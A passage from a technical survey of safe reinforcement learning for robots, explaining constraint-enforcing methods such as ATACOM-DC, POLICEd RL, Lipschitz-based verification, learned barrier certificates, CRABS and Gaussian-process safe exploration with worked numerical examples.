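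The experiment also started from a trained policy, which already produced roughly the right movements. A policy with random weights would probably have spent more time near the limits.

### Leaving retreat unrestricted

ATACOM slows movement away from a boundary as much as movement toward it. One centimetre from the boundary, the point robot's speed is 4% of the policy's output in either direction. A robot near a boundary therefore takes a long time to leave and learns little in that time.

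Magliano and colleagues corrected this in a 2026 version called ATACOM-DC, for "directional constraints". After compensating for drift, the software calculates how the policy's output would change each constraint:

ċᵢ = ∇kᵢ·G(s)u

If the result is negative, the robot is moving away from that limit, and the software effectively ignores the constraint for this step by replacing its α with a very large number, which makes α/√(1 + α²) almost 1. The point robot can then retreat at the full 1 metre per second, but it still approaches as slowly as before. In a corner, an action that moves the robot away from one wall and toward the other activates only the second wall's constraint.

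With a perfect model and perfect constraints, ATACOM-DC has the same guarantee as the original ATACOM, because it changes only how the robot executes actions that are already safe. The guarantee also requires that the mapping never reverses an action's direction.

Magliano and colleagues compared the two versions in simulation, with 15 runs per experiment. The tasks were air hockey, with the seven-joint arm and with a simpler three-joint arm, and a drone following a moving target around a pillar. The directional version learned faster in all three tasks and generally performed better at the end. In air hockey with the seven-joint arm, it scored more often and hit the puck harder. The same learning algorithm could not learn that task without a safety layer, so the constraints helped the robot learn it.

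Violations were close to zero with both versions. The directional version usually had fewer or about as many over the whole of training, because its policies learned to leave risky areas quickly, but it had more in the first stage, when the robot moved more freely. Faster shots also caused small violations, because the model left out the motors' torques and the controller that tracks the commands. For a physical robot, the extra early violations may matter more than the later reduction, because the robot could break before it learns the safer behavior. Nobody has yet reported a hardware test of ATACOM-DC. Magliano and colleagues name learning air hockey from scratch on the real table as future work.

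They also applied the idea to a variant of ATACOM that learns its constraints from data. Nobody has to write the constraints in advance, but the robot has to violate a constraint to find out where it lies. Some versions begin with an unconstrained warm-up phase, which would be unacceptable on expensive hardware.

### Shaping the policy near a boundary

*POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) builds the constraint into the policy network. The method needs no equations for the robot's dynamics, only a way to observe the next state after any state and action. But it handles only a single constraint of the form y ≤ d, where y is a weighted sum of the state's components, such as the height of a gripper.

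The designer defines a buffer of width r just inside the limit, where y lies between d − r and d. Extra terms in each layer of the network force the policy to be *affine* there, meaning that each component of its action is a weighted sum of the state's components plus a constant. Inside a box, an affine function is a weighted average of its values at the corners. If the robot's dynamics were affine too, and y did not rise at any corner, then y could not rise anywhere in the buffer, so the robot could never cross it.

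Real dynamics are only approximately affine. If ε is the largest error of an affine approximation to the rate of change of y, the policy must satisfy

ẏ ≤ −2ε at every corner of the buffer

One ε covers the error at the corners, so the approximation must fall at a rate of at least ε there, and therefore throughout the buffer. The other ε covers the error at points in between, where the true y may fall more slowly than the approximation but still can't rise. The buffer must also be wider than the greatest distance the robot can move toward the limit in one time step, or the robot could jump over it.

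In the researchers' example, a point moves in a square of side 1 and must not cross a line at height 0.7 from below. It can rise by at most 0.1 per step, so the buffer covers heights from 0.6 to 0.7. The dynamics are exactly linear, so ε is zero, and the point won't cross the line if the policy doesn't move it upward at any of the buffer's four corners. The number of corners doubles with each number added to the state, so a box-shaped buffer for an arm described by 14 numbers has 16,384 corners.

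The finished network needs no filter, unlike some filtered policies that came to depend on their filters and failed without them. But the guarantee applies only after training has produced a policy that passes the corner test. Earlier policies may cross the limit, so the method does not provide safe exploration. Preparing the test on hardware is also risky, because half the corners lie on the limit and a reliable estimate of ε requires data on many actions inside the buffer, including actions that push the robot toward the limit. If the data miss the largest error, the estimate is too small and the proof fails.

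Bouvier and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a pendulum and a seven-joint arm. On the arm, their policy satisfied the constraint better and earned more reward than the policies from the methods they compared it with. ATACOM handled 21 constraints on a physical arm, but it needed a model of how the arm responds.

The original version of POLICEd RL works only if the action directly affects the rate at which y changes. In *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems*, Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024) extended it to robots that control their acceleration. Their version uses the buffer to slow the robot before it reaches the limit. They tested it on a simulated pendulum and a simulated space shuttle landing. Both versions assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result.

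Testing only the corners is sufficient because the policy is affine inside the buffer. With an ordinary network, the designer would also have to check many points inside the buffer, and the number would depend on how sharply the policy can change between them.

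## Lipschitz bounds: checking a whole region from a finite number of points

The number that limits how sharply a function can change is its *Lipschitz constant*. A function q has Lipschitz constant L in a region if

|q(x) − q(y)| ≤ L·‖x − y‖

for every pair of points x and y in it. If a road's slope never exceeds 10%, for example, its height can't change by more than 1 metre over 10 metres. Any number larger than the steepest slope also satisfies the definition, so an engineer who doesn't know the exact value can work with an upper bound. With such a bound, a computer can prove that a safety condition holds in a whole region by checking a finite number of points.

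### The covering argument

Let q(x) ≥ 0 be a condition that must hold in every state of the region, such as the barrier condition with the policy's own action filled in. The computer divides the region into cells and evaluates q at the centre c of each one. If no point in a cell is further than r from the centre, then every x in the cell satisfies

q(x) ≥ q(c) − L·r

So if q is at least m at the centre and L·r ≤ m, then q is at least zero throughout the cell. If every cell passes, the condition holds in the whole region, including the infinitely many states the computer never evaluated.

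With L = 5 and r = 0.02, q can fall by at most 0.1 between the centre of a cell and its edge. A cell with q(c) = 0.12 therefore passes, while one with q(c) = 0.05 fails, although q may be positive everywhere in it. The computer can split such a cell and test the pieces, since halving r also halves the required margin. If q is negative at a centre, the condition is false there, so splitting the cell can't make all of it pass.

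The same argument, applied to time instead of space, gave the 2-centimetre margin for a robot that checks its distance from a wall every 0.02 seconds. That check needed few points because time has only one dimension.

### How the number of cells grows

Suppose the region is a unit cube, in which every number in the state runs from 0 to 1, and distance means the largest difference in any coordinate. With N cells per axis, each cell has a radius of 1/(2N), so the requirement L·r ≤ m becomes

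N ≥ L/(2m)

For L = 5 and m = 0.1, this gives 25 cells per axis, or 25^d cells in d dimensions.

| Numbers in the state | Cells | Time at a billion checks per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 625 | less than a microsecond |
| 4 | 390,625 | 0.4 milliseconds |
| 10 | about 9.5 × 10¹³ | 26 hours |
| 14 | about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1,200 years |

The last row corresponds to a seven-joint arm. The grids used in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability grow in the same way, but filters that simulate a backup policy avoid this growth.

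A small reduction in L can greatly shorten the check, because the total number of cells is the number per axis raised to the power of the number of dimensions. If an engineer can show that L is at most 2.5 instead of 5, the arm needs only 13 cells per axis, and the check takes about six and a half weeks instead of 1,200 years. The number of cells also depends on how distance is measured. If L = 5 applied to straight-line distance, the arm would need 94 cells per axis, because the corners of a cell would count as further from its centre.

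The value of q depends on the policy, so every policy update during learning requires a new check. Each check takes 26 hours for a robot with ten numbers in its state, so the robot could update its policy less than once a day.

### Three constants

The L in the covering argument usually combines three constants. The policy's constant L_π limits how much the action changes when the state changes. The dynamics' constant L_f limits how much the next state changes when the current state and action change. The certificate's constant L_V limits how much the certificate V changes from one state to another. A *certificate*, such as a barrier function, is a function whose properties, once checked, prove that the policy is safe.

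Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-Based Verification of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Policies*, combine the three as follows. Take two states that are a distance r apart, with distance now meaning the sum of the differences in all coordinates. The policy's actions in them differ by at most L_π·r, so the state and action together differ by at most (L_π + 1)·r. The next states differ by at most L_f times that amount, and the certificate's values in those next states by at most K·r, where

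K = L_V·L_f·(L_π + 1)

A loose bound on any of the three constants makes the check take more computation. If L_V is 2, L_f is 1.2 and L_π is 3, then K is 9.6. If the engineer can only show that L_π is at most 30, K rises to 74.4, and a four-dimensional check needs about 3,600 times as many cells.

Badings and colleagues check a finished policy for a system with known dynamics and random disturbances. The policy must have a probability of at least ρ of reaching a goal without first entering an unsafe state. Their certificate is a neural network whose output is never negative, is at most 1 in every starting state and is at least 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state. Until the system reaches the goal, this output must fall on average at every step. If ρ = 0.99, the output would have to rise from at most 1 to at least 100 for the system to become unsafe. A non-negative quantity that falls on average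 has at most a 1% chance of rising that much.

One program trains the certificate and another checks it cell by cell, sending any failures back as new training examples. The checker has to divide both the states and the possible disturbances into cells. To save computation, it refines a cell only where smaller cells could change the result. With this refinement and tighter bounds on the networks' Lipschitz constants, Badings and colleagues proved higher success probabilities in less time than earlier verifiers.

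### Bounding a neural network's constant

Engineers can bound the constants of the policy and the certificate without any experiment, because both are functions that they built. A typical network alternates between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The common choices of simple function never increase the distance between two inputs. Each matrix W increases it by at most a factor ‖W‖, the most that it can stretch any vector. Multiplying these factors gives a bound for the whole network:

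L ≤ ‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖·…·‖W_k‖

This product is often far larger than the network's exact Lipschitz constant. Suppose the first layer multiplies one coordinate by 3 and the other by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse. The product of the factors is 9, but the two layers together shrink each coordinate to at most 0.3 of its original size. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large network. Researchers therefore look for bounds that are tighter than the product and still quick to compute.

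A network can also be designed so that its Lipschitz constant can't exceed a chosen value, however training changes the weights. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, compared four such designs in the video game Pong. Two designs that limit each layer separately never learned to win when the bound was 20 or less. A design that accounts for how weights and activation functions interact still played well at a bound of 10, so a crude way of enforcing a bound can exclude good policies that satisfy it.

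### The constant of the dynamics

A physical robot has no weights to inspect, but if engineers know its equations of motion, they can calculate a bound on L_f that is as reliable as the equations. Measurements alone can't establish a bound, because the robot could respond much more sharply in a narrow region between any two measured states, and the data would look the same.

Such regions exist in ordinary tasks. A gripper moving down through the air behaves almost the same at 5 millimetres above a table as at 1 millimetre, but when it touches the table, its speed drops to zero within a fraction of a millimetre. An estimate of L_f from movements in the air would not reflect this change.

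Underestimating L invalidates the proof. In the earlier example with L = 5 and r = 0.02, a cell with q(c) = 0.12 passed. If the true constant is 8, q can fall by 0.16 within the cell, so the cell may contain states where q is as low as −0.04. Overestimating L leaves the proof valid but rules out useful movement. With L = 50, every centre would need a margin of 1 instead of 0.1, so the check would reject many safe states.

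The simplest estimate of the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope between any two measured points, but this is never above the true value and usually below it. In *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) correct for this with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. They draw many batches of sample pairs and record the steepest slope in each batch. They then fit these maxima with a distribution that has an upper limit, and estimate the constant as the fitted limit plus an allowance for the error of the fit. They use a statistical test to check whether the distribution describes the data well enough.

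The estimated Lipschitz constant is at least as large as the true one with a probability ρ that the user chooses, though only in the limit of infinitely large batches. The full guarantee relies on three such estimates and holds with probability at least ρ³, or about 97% if ρ is 0.99. It covers the robot's whole future, unlike guarantees that apply to one episode at a time.

Knuth and colleagues don't need the constant of the full dynamics. They first train a model and then estimate how quickly its error changes from one point to another. If e is the model's largest error at the training points, and no point in the region is further than b from a training point, then the error anywhere in the region is at most

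ε = L·b + e

In their one-dimensional example, L is 0.19, b is 0.36 and e is 0.12, so the model's error is at most 0.19. A planner keeps the robot at least ε inside the region the data cover. This is the same covering argument, with training points in place of cell centres.

They demonstrated the method with learned models of a drone with a six-dimensional state and a seven-joint KUKA arm. A planner that used the same models but ignored their error could become unsafe. The models were complete before planning began, so neither robot was learning while the guarantee applied. The method also needs independent samples from the whole region of interest, so a physical robot would have to try many states and actions before it had any protection. Many theorems on safe exploration avoid this problem by assuming that a suitable Lipschitz constant is already known.

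### A smooth policy can still be unsafe

Engineers can choose L_π, but its size does not determine whether a policy is safe. A policy that drives toward a wall at full speed in every state has a Lipschitz constant of zero. A policy that lets a cart coast and then brakes fully at the last safe moment never hits the wall, but it has no finite Lipschitz constant because its action jumps where braking begins.

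A small Lipschitz constant makes a policy less sensitive to errors in its input. In a second experiment, Barbara and colleagues trained policies to swing a simulated pendulum upright and hold it there. The policy without a bound learned to switch abruptly between full torque in opposite directions, so a tiny measurement error near the switching point could reverse the motor. With a bound of 4, the policy changed its torque more gradually and scored almost as well, at −157 compared with −153 (higher is better). When measurements arrived 0.1 seconds late, only the bounded policy could keep the pendulum upright. A bound of 3 made performance worse, because swinging up a pendulum well requires sharp changes in torque. The task had no safety constraint, so the experiment tested reliability but not whether a bound helps a policy avoid forbidden states.

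A Lipschitz bound on a learned policy can help prove safety when the policy only adds corrections to a conventional controller. In *Robust Optimal Safe and Stability Guaranteeing Reinforcement Learning Control for Quadcopter* (Gu and Kumar, 2024), a conventional controller steers a simulated drone toward a target position, and a neural network corrects the thrust of the four rotors. Using a model with 12 state variables, Gu and Kumar calculated that the drone stays in a safe region and settles at the target if the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1.2613. Their calculation allows the actual thrust and torques to differ from the commanded ones by up to 5%. It covers only starting states in a limited region, where the drone is within 1.89 metres of the target along each axis and tilts by no more than about 14 degrees.

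After training, the network's Lipschitz constant was at most 3.1519. Gu and Kumar multiplied the weights of its last layer by 0.4, which lowered the bound to 1.2608 and met the condition, but also made every correction 60% smaller. In simulation, the drone still reached a target 1.4 metres away faster than with the conventional controller alone. The method worked only because they had a tight bound on the network's constant. A cruder estimate, which multiplies layer norms and measures distance differently, gave 2,920. To meet the condition with that estimate, they would have had to scale the network down until it had almost no influence.

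A network that always outputs zero also satisfies the condition. The drone is then stable because the conventional controller keeps it in the air, and it would fall with the network alone. The limit of 1.2613 is how much a network may disturb a controller that already works.

Gu and Kumar rescaled the network only after training, so their guarantee didn't apply to the policies used during training. Rescaling after every update could extend the guarantee to those policies, at least in the model. The network's Lipschitz constant doesn't limit exploration noise, which is random and doesn't depend on the state, so the noise would still need separate treatment.

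### Learning the certificate

Writing a certificate by hand takes expert work for each new robot, so many researchers train a neural network to find one, while others compute one directly from data. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) constructs a barrier function from samples of a system's behavior. *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates* (Wang, Wu and Singh, 2026) trains certificates that remain valid when the model is slightly wrong. *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad, 2025) replaces the certificate with a database of safe actions and estimates Lipschitz constants while the system runs. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2021) introduces CRABS, the earliest of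 the four methods, which learns a policy, a model and a certificate together.

The researchers tested all four methods only in simulation or on systems of equations. Two of the methods protected a system during learning. Kostelac and colleagues used action limits computed from a full model during training, and used the Lipschitz-based filter only afterward. Only CRABS protected the system while it was still learning the dynamics.

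| Method | System | Numbers in the state | Source of the dynamics | Learning under protection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and colleagues | Three sets of equations | 2 | Samples and a known Lipschitz constant | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Pendulum, spacecraft docking | 2 and 4 | Known equations | No |
| Kostelac and colleagues | Flexible aircraft wing | 5 | Full model during training | Yes, within limits computed from the model |
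| CRABS | Pendulum, cart with a pole | 2 to 4 | Model learned from data | Yes |

### A proof from samples

Strong and colleagues start with measured transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. They connect the measured states into triangles and give the barrier function W a value at each corner. Inside a triangle, W is a weighted average of the corner values. In their convention, W is negative in the safe set. They use an optimization program to search for corner values that make this set as large as possible.

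At each corner, the condition that keeps the system in the set includes an extra term

b·L·c

where b is the steepest slope of W, L is the constant of the dynamics and c is the length of the triangle's longest side. If the condition holds at the corners with this term included, it holds everywhere in the triangle. Because the term depends on the size of each triangle, the method needs dense samples only in places where the condition is hard to satisfy.

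The nonlinear test system had L = 4.05 and was sampled at 10,201 points on a grid with a spacing of 0.02. Even with this fine grid, L·c was about 0.11 in a square only 2 units wide. The method still found a larger safe set than a standard calculation based on the system's equations. On a linear system with a control input, it came close to the largest possible safe set using 441 states with 21 actions each.

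This guarantee is deterministic, but it assumes a correct value of L. The researchers knew the equations for the test systems. The data had to cover the whole region, including states from which the system leaves it, so a physical robot could not safely collect them in this way. Covering four dimensions at the same spacing would require about 104 million samples. The usual method for connecting the samples becomes difficult to use beyond about six dimensions, although newer methods can handle up to 17.

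### Certificates that tolerate model errors

Wang and colleagues use a certificate V that must fall by at least ε at every step until the system reaches its goal. Its value is higher in the unsafe states than in any starting state, so a system whose value keeps falling can't become unsafe. If the real next state differs from the predicted one by up to δ, the value there can be higher than predicted by up to L_V·δ. The certificate therefore still works if

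δ < ε / L_V

A certificate with a smaller Lipschitz constant tolerates larger errors. Wang and colleagues first trained a policy with ordinary reinforcement learning, then trained it further together with the certificate. One version of their method penalized the product of the layer norms if it exceeded a chosen limit. They used a verification program to search for states that violated the certificate's conditions, and trained on those states until the program found no more.

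The paper's headline improvement comes from its main comparison, in which the largest error the verifier could certify for the pendulum rose from 0.0015 to 0.0084. When the researchers repeated the experiment five times, the average rose much less, from 0.0042 to 0.0072 radians, or about 0.4 degrees per step. In the docking task, where a small spacecraft approaches another one, the average rose from 0.0086 to 0.0163, or roughly 1.6 centimetres of position.

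These figures come from the verifier, which examines the network directly. The formula δ < ε/L_V alone would have certified only about 0.0012 for the pendulum and 0.005 for the spacecraft, between a sixth and a third of the verifier's figures. The Lipschitz constant was therefore more useful as a training target than as the final proof.

The constant can't be arbitrarily small, because V has to fall by ε in a single step, and a function that is too flat can't fall that much over such a short distance. In the docking task, training with a limit of 0.8 did not succeed within 12 hours, while a limit of 1 worked.

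Tests with random errors would not have revealed the weakness that the certificates address. With an ordinary certificate, the pendulum reached its goal in every trial with random errors of up to 0.05 in each number of its state. When the errors were chosen to do the most harm, errors of up to 0.01 reduced the success rate to 39%. The rate was 70% with the Lipschitz penalty and 89% with a version that trained on harmful errors.

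### Estimating the constants while the system runs

Kostelac and colleagues designed their filter for systems that lack the time or computing power to solve an optimization problem at every step. During training, a planning program with a full model computes safe ranges of actions for a flexible aircraft wing in gusts. The learner picks actions within these ranges, and the software stores the states, actions and next states that satisfied every constraint.

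In operation, the controller looks up stored states close to the current one and averages their actions, giving nearer states more weight. The filter then bounds how far the next state can be from a stored next state that is known to be safe. If x̄ and ū are the stored state and action and T is the length of a time step, the distance is at most

(1 + T·L_x)·‖x − x̄‖ + T·L_u·‖u − ū‖

where L_x and L_u limit how strongly the dynamics react to changes in the state and the action. The filter accepts the action if this distance is smaller than the stored state's margin to the nearest constraint. Otherwise it switches to a cautious default action or retrains the policy for the current state.

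Suppose T is 0.001 seconds, L_x is 100, L_u is 50, the states differ by 0.01 and the actions by 0.1. The bound is 0.016, so a margin of 0.02 is enough. If L_x is really 1,000, the correct bound is 0.025, which exceeds the margin, and the filter should have rejected the action.

Such an error is possible because the filter re-estimates L_x at every step by slightly changing one number in the state and computing how the dynamics respond. This gives the slope at one point, but the proof requires the steepest slope anywhere between the current state and the stored one. The computation also requires a model of the dynamics, although the filter is supposed to work without one.

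In practice, the filter uses a simplified formula that checks each state variable separately and counts only the difference in that variable. Two wings at the same height but moving at different speeds will be at different heights a moment later, and the simplified formula leaves this out. The effect is small at a thousand steps per second, but leaving it out means the guarantee is no longer proven.

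In 1,000 simulated gusts, the wing's average overshoot was 6.9 millimetres with the combined method, 8.0 with the planning program and 8.1 with reinforcement learning alone. These figures measure how well the controller dampens gusts. Kostelac and colleagues don't report how often the filter rejected an action or whether a rejected action would have violated a constraint.

### Zero violations during learning

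CRABS starts with no knowledge of the dynamics and a safe policy that earns little reward. It then repeatedly collects data inside the certified set, improves its dynamics model, trains a new certificate and improves the policy. The certificate h must be positive in the starting state and negative in every unsafe state. Luo and Ma define h so that both conditions hold for any network weights.

Training has to achieve the third condition, that the policy never leads from a state with h ≥ 0 to one with h < 0. The algorithm searches for the worst state, where the policy comes closest to leaving the set or leaves it by the most, instead of covering the set with cells. It then adjusts the certificate to correct this. It keeps many candidates for the worst state and updates them as the certificate changes. The algorithm trains the policy in the same way, so that the policy stays inside the certified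 set while it learns to earn more reward.

To explore, the robot considers several noisy variations of the policy's action and executes one that the model predicts will keep it in the set. If none qualifies, it uses the certified policy without noise. As the model becomes more accurate, the algorithm can certify more states, and the robot has more room to explore.

Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four tasks with a simulated pendulum or a pole on a cart. In three of them, the best policy has to operate close to the safety limit. The pendulum's motor had only 40% of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal, so it could not stop every fall, unlike the stronger motors in the pendulum tests of Cheng and colleagues and of RLBUS. In one task, the robot had to tilt the pendulum to the largest angle at which the motor could still balance it, so a small overshoot could make recovery impossible.

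In four runs of each task, CRABS never violated a constraint during training. The other algorithms violated constraints in dozens to hundreds of episodes, and even on the simplest task they needed at least 80 unsafe episodes. Two of them had also received earlier data that included unsafe behavior. CRABS learned reasonable policies, although soft actor-critic, which has no safety mechanism, earned more reward in the two cart tasks. When Luo and Ma replaced the learned certificate with a hand-written safe region, violations returned because sometimes no available action would keep the system inside the region.

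The zero violations were observed in experiments, not proved, because a search can miss a bad state. The state spaces have only two to four dimensions, so the researchers could have added a covering check, but it would have proved safety only for the learned model. The safety argument for the real system requires the model to predict a range that always contains the true next state. CRABS approximates this range with the predictions of several networks trained on the same data, which Luo and Ma describe as a heuristic. If all the networks make the same mistake, the range misses the true state and the certificate no longer guarantees the robot's safety.

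Luo and Ma chose small systems because a model of a larger one needs far more data before it can predict long movements well. Avoiding the grid removes one obstacle to protecting an arm whose state has 14 numbers, but the arm would still have to learn its dynamics safely before the certificate would be reliable.

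## Learning unknown dynamics without leaving the safe region

The guarantees described so far depend on some knowledge of the dynamics, such as equations, an accurate simulator or a Lipschitz constant. A robot without an accurate model can learn one from data, but it has to move to collect the data, and a wrong move can damage it.

### Why the first trial needs prior knowledge

Suppose a robot stands near the edge of a table and can turn its motor in one of two directions. One direction moves it toward the middle and the other drives it over the edge, but the motor could be wired either way. Whichever direction the robot tries first, it would fall with one of the two wirings, so no algorithm can guarantee a safe first move. The robot can stay safe by not moving, but then it learns nothing about the wiring.

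A very small turn would reveal the wiring at little risk only if small commands have small effects, which is an assumption about the dynamics. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) write in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* that safe learning is impossible in general without such assumptions. If the dynamics are discontinuous, a slight change in the policy may produce completely different behavior.

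*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) proves that some form of continuity is necessary. A robot that stays safe can collect data only inside the region it is already allowed to use. To enlarge that region, it must become more certain about what happens outside, and data from inside helps only if nearby states behave similarly.

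In addition to continuity, safe learning requires a starting point. Some methods start with a policy that engineers already consider safe. For a mobile robot, Sukhija and colleagues suggest one that barely moves it. Other methods start with a rough model and a limit on its error, then look for a policy that is safe under every model within that limit. If no such policy exists, the robot can't start learning.

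### Growing a safe region

Most methods for safely learning unknown dynamics repeat the same loop. The robot starts in a small region where it has a safe policy. The software fits a model to the available data, with error bars that show how far the true dynamics may be from the prediction. It then permits only actions whose worst plausible outcome is safe. New data narrow the error bars, including those just outside the region, so more states qualify as safe and the region grows.

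Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, use a version of this loop that needs no statistics. They assume that the dynamics involve no chance and that engineers know two Lipschitz constants, L_s for changes in the state and L_a for changes in the action. If the robot has once taken action a′ in state s′ and reached s″, then action a in state s must lead to a state within

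L_s·|s − s′| + L_a·|a − a′|

of s″. A state counts as safe if the robot can certainly get back from it to the region where it started.

In one simulation, a robot jumps along a line. The ground is firm up to 3 units from the centre. Further out, mud makes the jumps shorter, and at 9 units the robot is permanently stuck. The constants are L_s = 3 and L_a = 1. Suppose the robot has recorded that a 3-unit jump toward the centre from position 3 lands at the centre. Position 4 is 1 unit away from position 3, so the same jump from there must land within L_s × 1 = 3 units of the centre. That is firm ground, so position 4 is safe even though the robot has never been there.

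If the same holds on the other side, the safe region now reaches 4 units in both directions. The jump can then safely land up to 4 units from the centre, which makes positions up to 4.33 safe. Repeating the argument extends the region to 4.5 units, but the robot needs new data to go further. If it tries the same jump from position 4.5, the mud shortens the jump by a quarter and the robot lands at 2.25. This single measurement extends the region on that side to about 5.6.

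In this simulation, robots that jumped at random got stuck after a few actions, while the safe algorithm explored without getting stuck. Its guarantee holds with certainty if its assumptions are true. But both test systems had only one state variable, and neither was a physical robot. The algorithm has to explore the boundary piece by piece, and the number of states along it grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

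### Error bars from data

Statistical models can draw more from each measurement. A *Gaussian process* predicts an unknown function and attaches an error bar to every prediction. The designer chooses a *kernel*, a formula k(z, z′) for how strongly the function's values at two inputs are related. For a robot's dynamics, each input z is a state together with an action. A common kernel is

k(z, z′) = exp( −‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ² )

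where ℓ sets how far the influence of a measurement reaches. Before any data arrive, the standard deviation of the prediction is 1 everywhere. After one measurement at z₁ with noise of standard deviation σ_w, it is

σ(z) = √( 1 − k(z, z₁)² / (1 + σ_w²) )

If σ_w is 0.1, the standard deviation falls to 0.10 at the measured point and rises with distance from it, to 0.48 at ℓ/2, 0.80 at ℓ and 0.99 at 2ℓ. The model is therefore precise only near where the robot has been.

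To turn these error bars into a guarantee, researchers multiply them by a factor β. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics f and the prediction μ then satisfy

|f(z) − μ(z)| ≤ β·σ(z)

for every input at once, however much data the robot collects. The factor β depends on a number B, which limits how large and how irregular the initial model's error can be. The designer has to supply B, and measurements alone can't establish it, any more than they can establish a Lipschitz constant.

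Gaussian processes also become slow with large datasets, because ten times as many measurements take about a thousand times as much computation. An *ensemble*, a group of neural networks like the one in CRABS, avoids this problem by using the spread of the networks' predictions as the error bar. Ensembles can handle long recordings and many state variables, but no theorem guarantees that the true dynamics lie within the spread.

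### From a pendulum to a robot arm

Berkenkamp and colleagues combined Gaussian processes with a *Lyapunov function* v, a certificate that is zero at a goal state and positive everywhere else. Like the certificates of Wang and colleagues, v must fall at every step. This keeps the robot in the region where v is below some level c and brings it to the goal.

When the dynamics are uncertain, the software checks at each point on a grid that the highest plausible value of v after the next step is lower than the current value, with a margin to cover the states between grid points. The robot then takes measurements where predictions inside the safe region are most uncertain. If it reaches the edge, the current policy brings it back. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot never leaves the region where it can recover. They also prove that it eventually explores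 everything this method can show to be safe, up to a chosen accuracy.

In their experiment, a neural network learned to balance a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover from large angles. The initial model used too low a mass and left out friction. The pendulum never fell during learning, and the safe region grew considerably within 50 measurements. To speed up learning, the researchers set β to 2, which is lower than the theorem requires. The error bars then hold with high probability at each state separately, but not at all states together. The grid also limits the method to systems with few state variables.

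GoSafeOpt, by Sukhija and colleagues, tunes a few settings of a conventional controller instead of modelling the robot's dynamics, so it needs no grid over the robot's states. It uses a Gaussian process to predict how each combination of settings affects performance and safety. The safety value is the smallest margin at any moment of a trial, such as the closest distance to a wall, so requiring it to stay above zero constrains every step. Sukhija and colleagues prove that all the trials are safe with probability at least 1 − δ.

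An earlier method, SafeOpt, expands outward from the initial safe settings, so it can't cross a band of unsafe ones. GoSafeOpt can sometimes find safe settings on the other side. During safe trials, it records every state the robot visits and the settings in use, because those settings will be safe if the robot returns to that state. It then tries unfamiliar settings while monitoring the robot's state. Before the robot strays too far from the recorded states, GoSafeOpt switches to the recorded settings with the largest safety margin.

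Suppose the recorded settings keep the arm at least 10 centimetres from a wall, and the arm can move 2 centimetres between measurements. If this margin changes by at most 1 centimetre per centimetre of movement, the trial may continue while the arm is within 8 centimetres of a recorded state. If the trial ends without a switch, the new settings are safe, and the algorithm can explore around them.

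Sukhija and colleagues first tested GoSafeOpt on a simulated Franka arm, with 20 runs of 200 trials for each task. When the arm had to reach a target, the safe settings formed two separate regions. SafeOpt stayed in the first, while GoSafeOpt found the second and a much better controller. About 4 of GoSafeOpt's 4,000 trials (0.1%) were unsafe. When the arm had to follow a path, all of GoSafeOpt's trials were safe, while a method that only discourages unsafe trials averaged more than 15 unsafe ones per run.

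On the physical Franka arm, GoSafeOpt tuned a controller to follow a path near a wall and again found better settings than SafeOpt. Few experiments in this field involve learning on hardware under a constraint that applies at every step, as this one did. However, the simulated tasks had only two and four adjustable settings, while a neural network policy has thousands of weights.

### SOOPER and the cautious policy

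*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, which trains neural network policies on a physical robot. SOOPER needs a *prior policy*, a cautious policy that engineers obtain from a simulator or recorded data. This policy must be safe but may perform poorly.

SOOPER's safety requirement is a cost budget d, not an every-step constraint. At each control step t, the learned policy proposes an action a, and the robot executes it only if

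(cost so far) + γᵗ·Q(s, a) < d

Q is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the robot takes this action and then follows the prior policy. If the sum reaches d, the robot executes the prior policy's action instead. At every step, the estimate adds a penalty to the predicted cost of λ times the model's error bar, where λ is a weight.

Ignoring the discount γ, suppose the budget is 10, a car has already incurred a cost of 4, and the model predicts a further cost of 3. With an uncertainty penalty of 2, the total is 9, so the car executes the proposed action. On a less familiar part of the track, the penalty might be 4, which brings the total to 11, so the prior policy takes over. As the car collects data, the penalty shrinks and the same action becomes acceptable.

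The learned policy trains mostly inside the learned model, where crashes are harmless. A simulated episode ends as soon as the prior policy would take over, and the learner receives a low estimate of the reward the prior policy would earn from there. The learner therefore benefits from avoiding a takeover only if it can earn more reward without one. Wendl and colleagues also add a bonus for visiting uncertain states, so a single objective covers both earning reward and enlarging the set of safe policies.

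The first theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot's behavior stays within the budget in every episode. The second bounds how far the robot's total reward falls short of the best safe policy's. This shortfall grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode approaches zero.

Both theorems rest on four assumptions:

- The random disturbances follow a normal distribution.
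- Engineers know Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, the reward and the cost.
- They also know the bound B for the Gaussian process.
- The prior policy meets the budget under every model that is plausible before learning begins.

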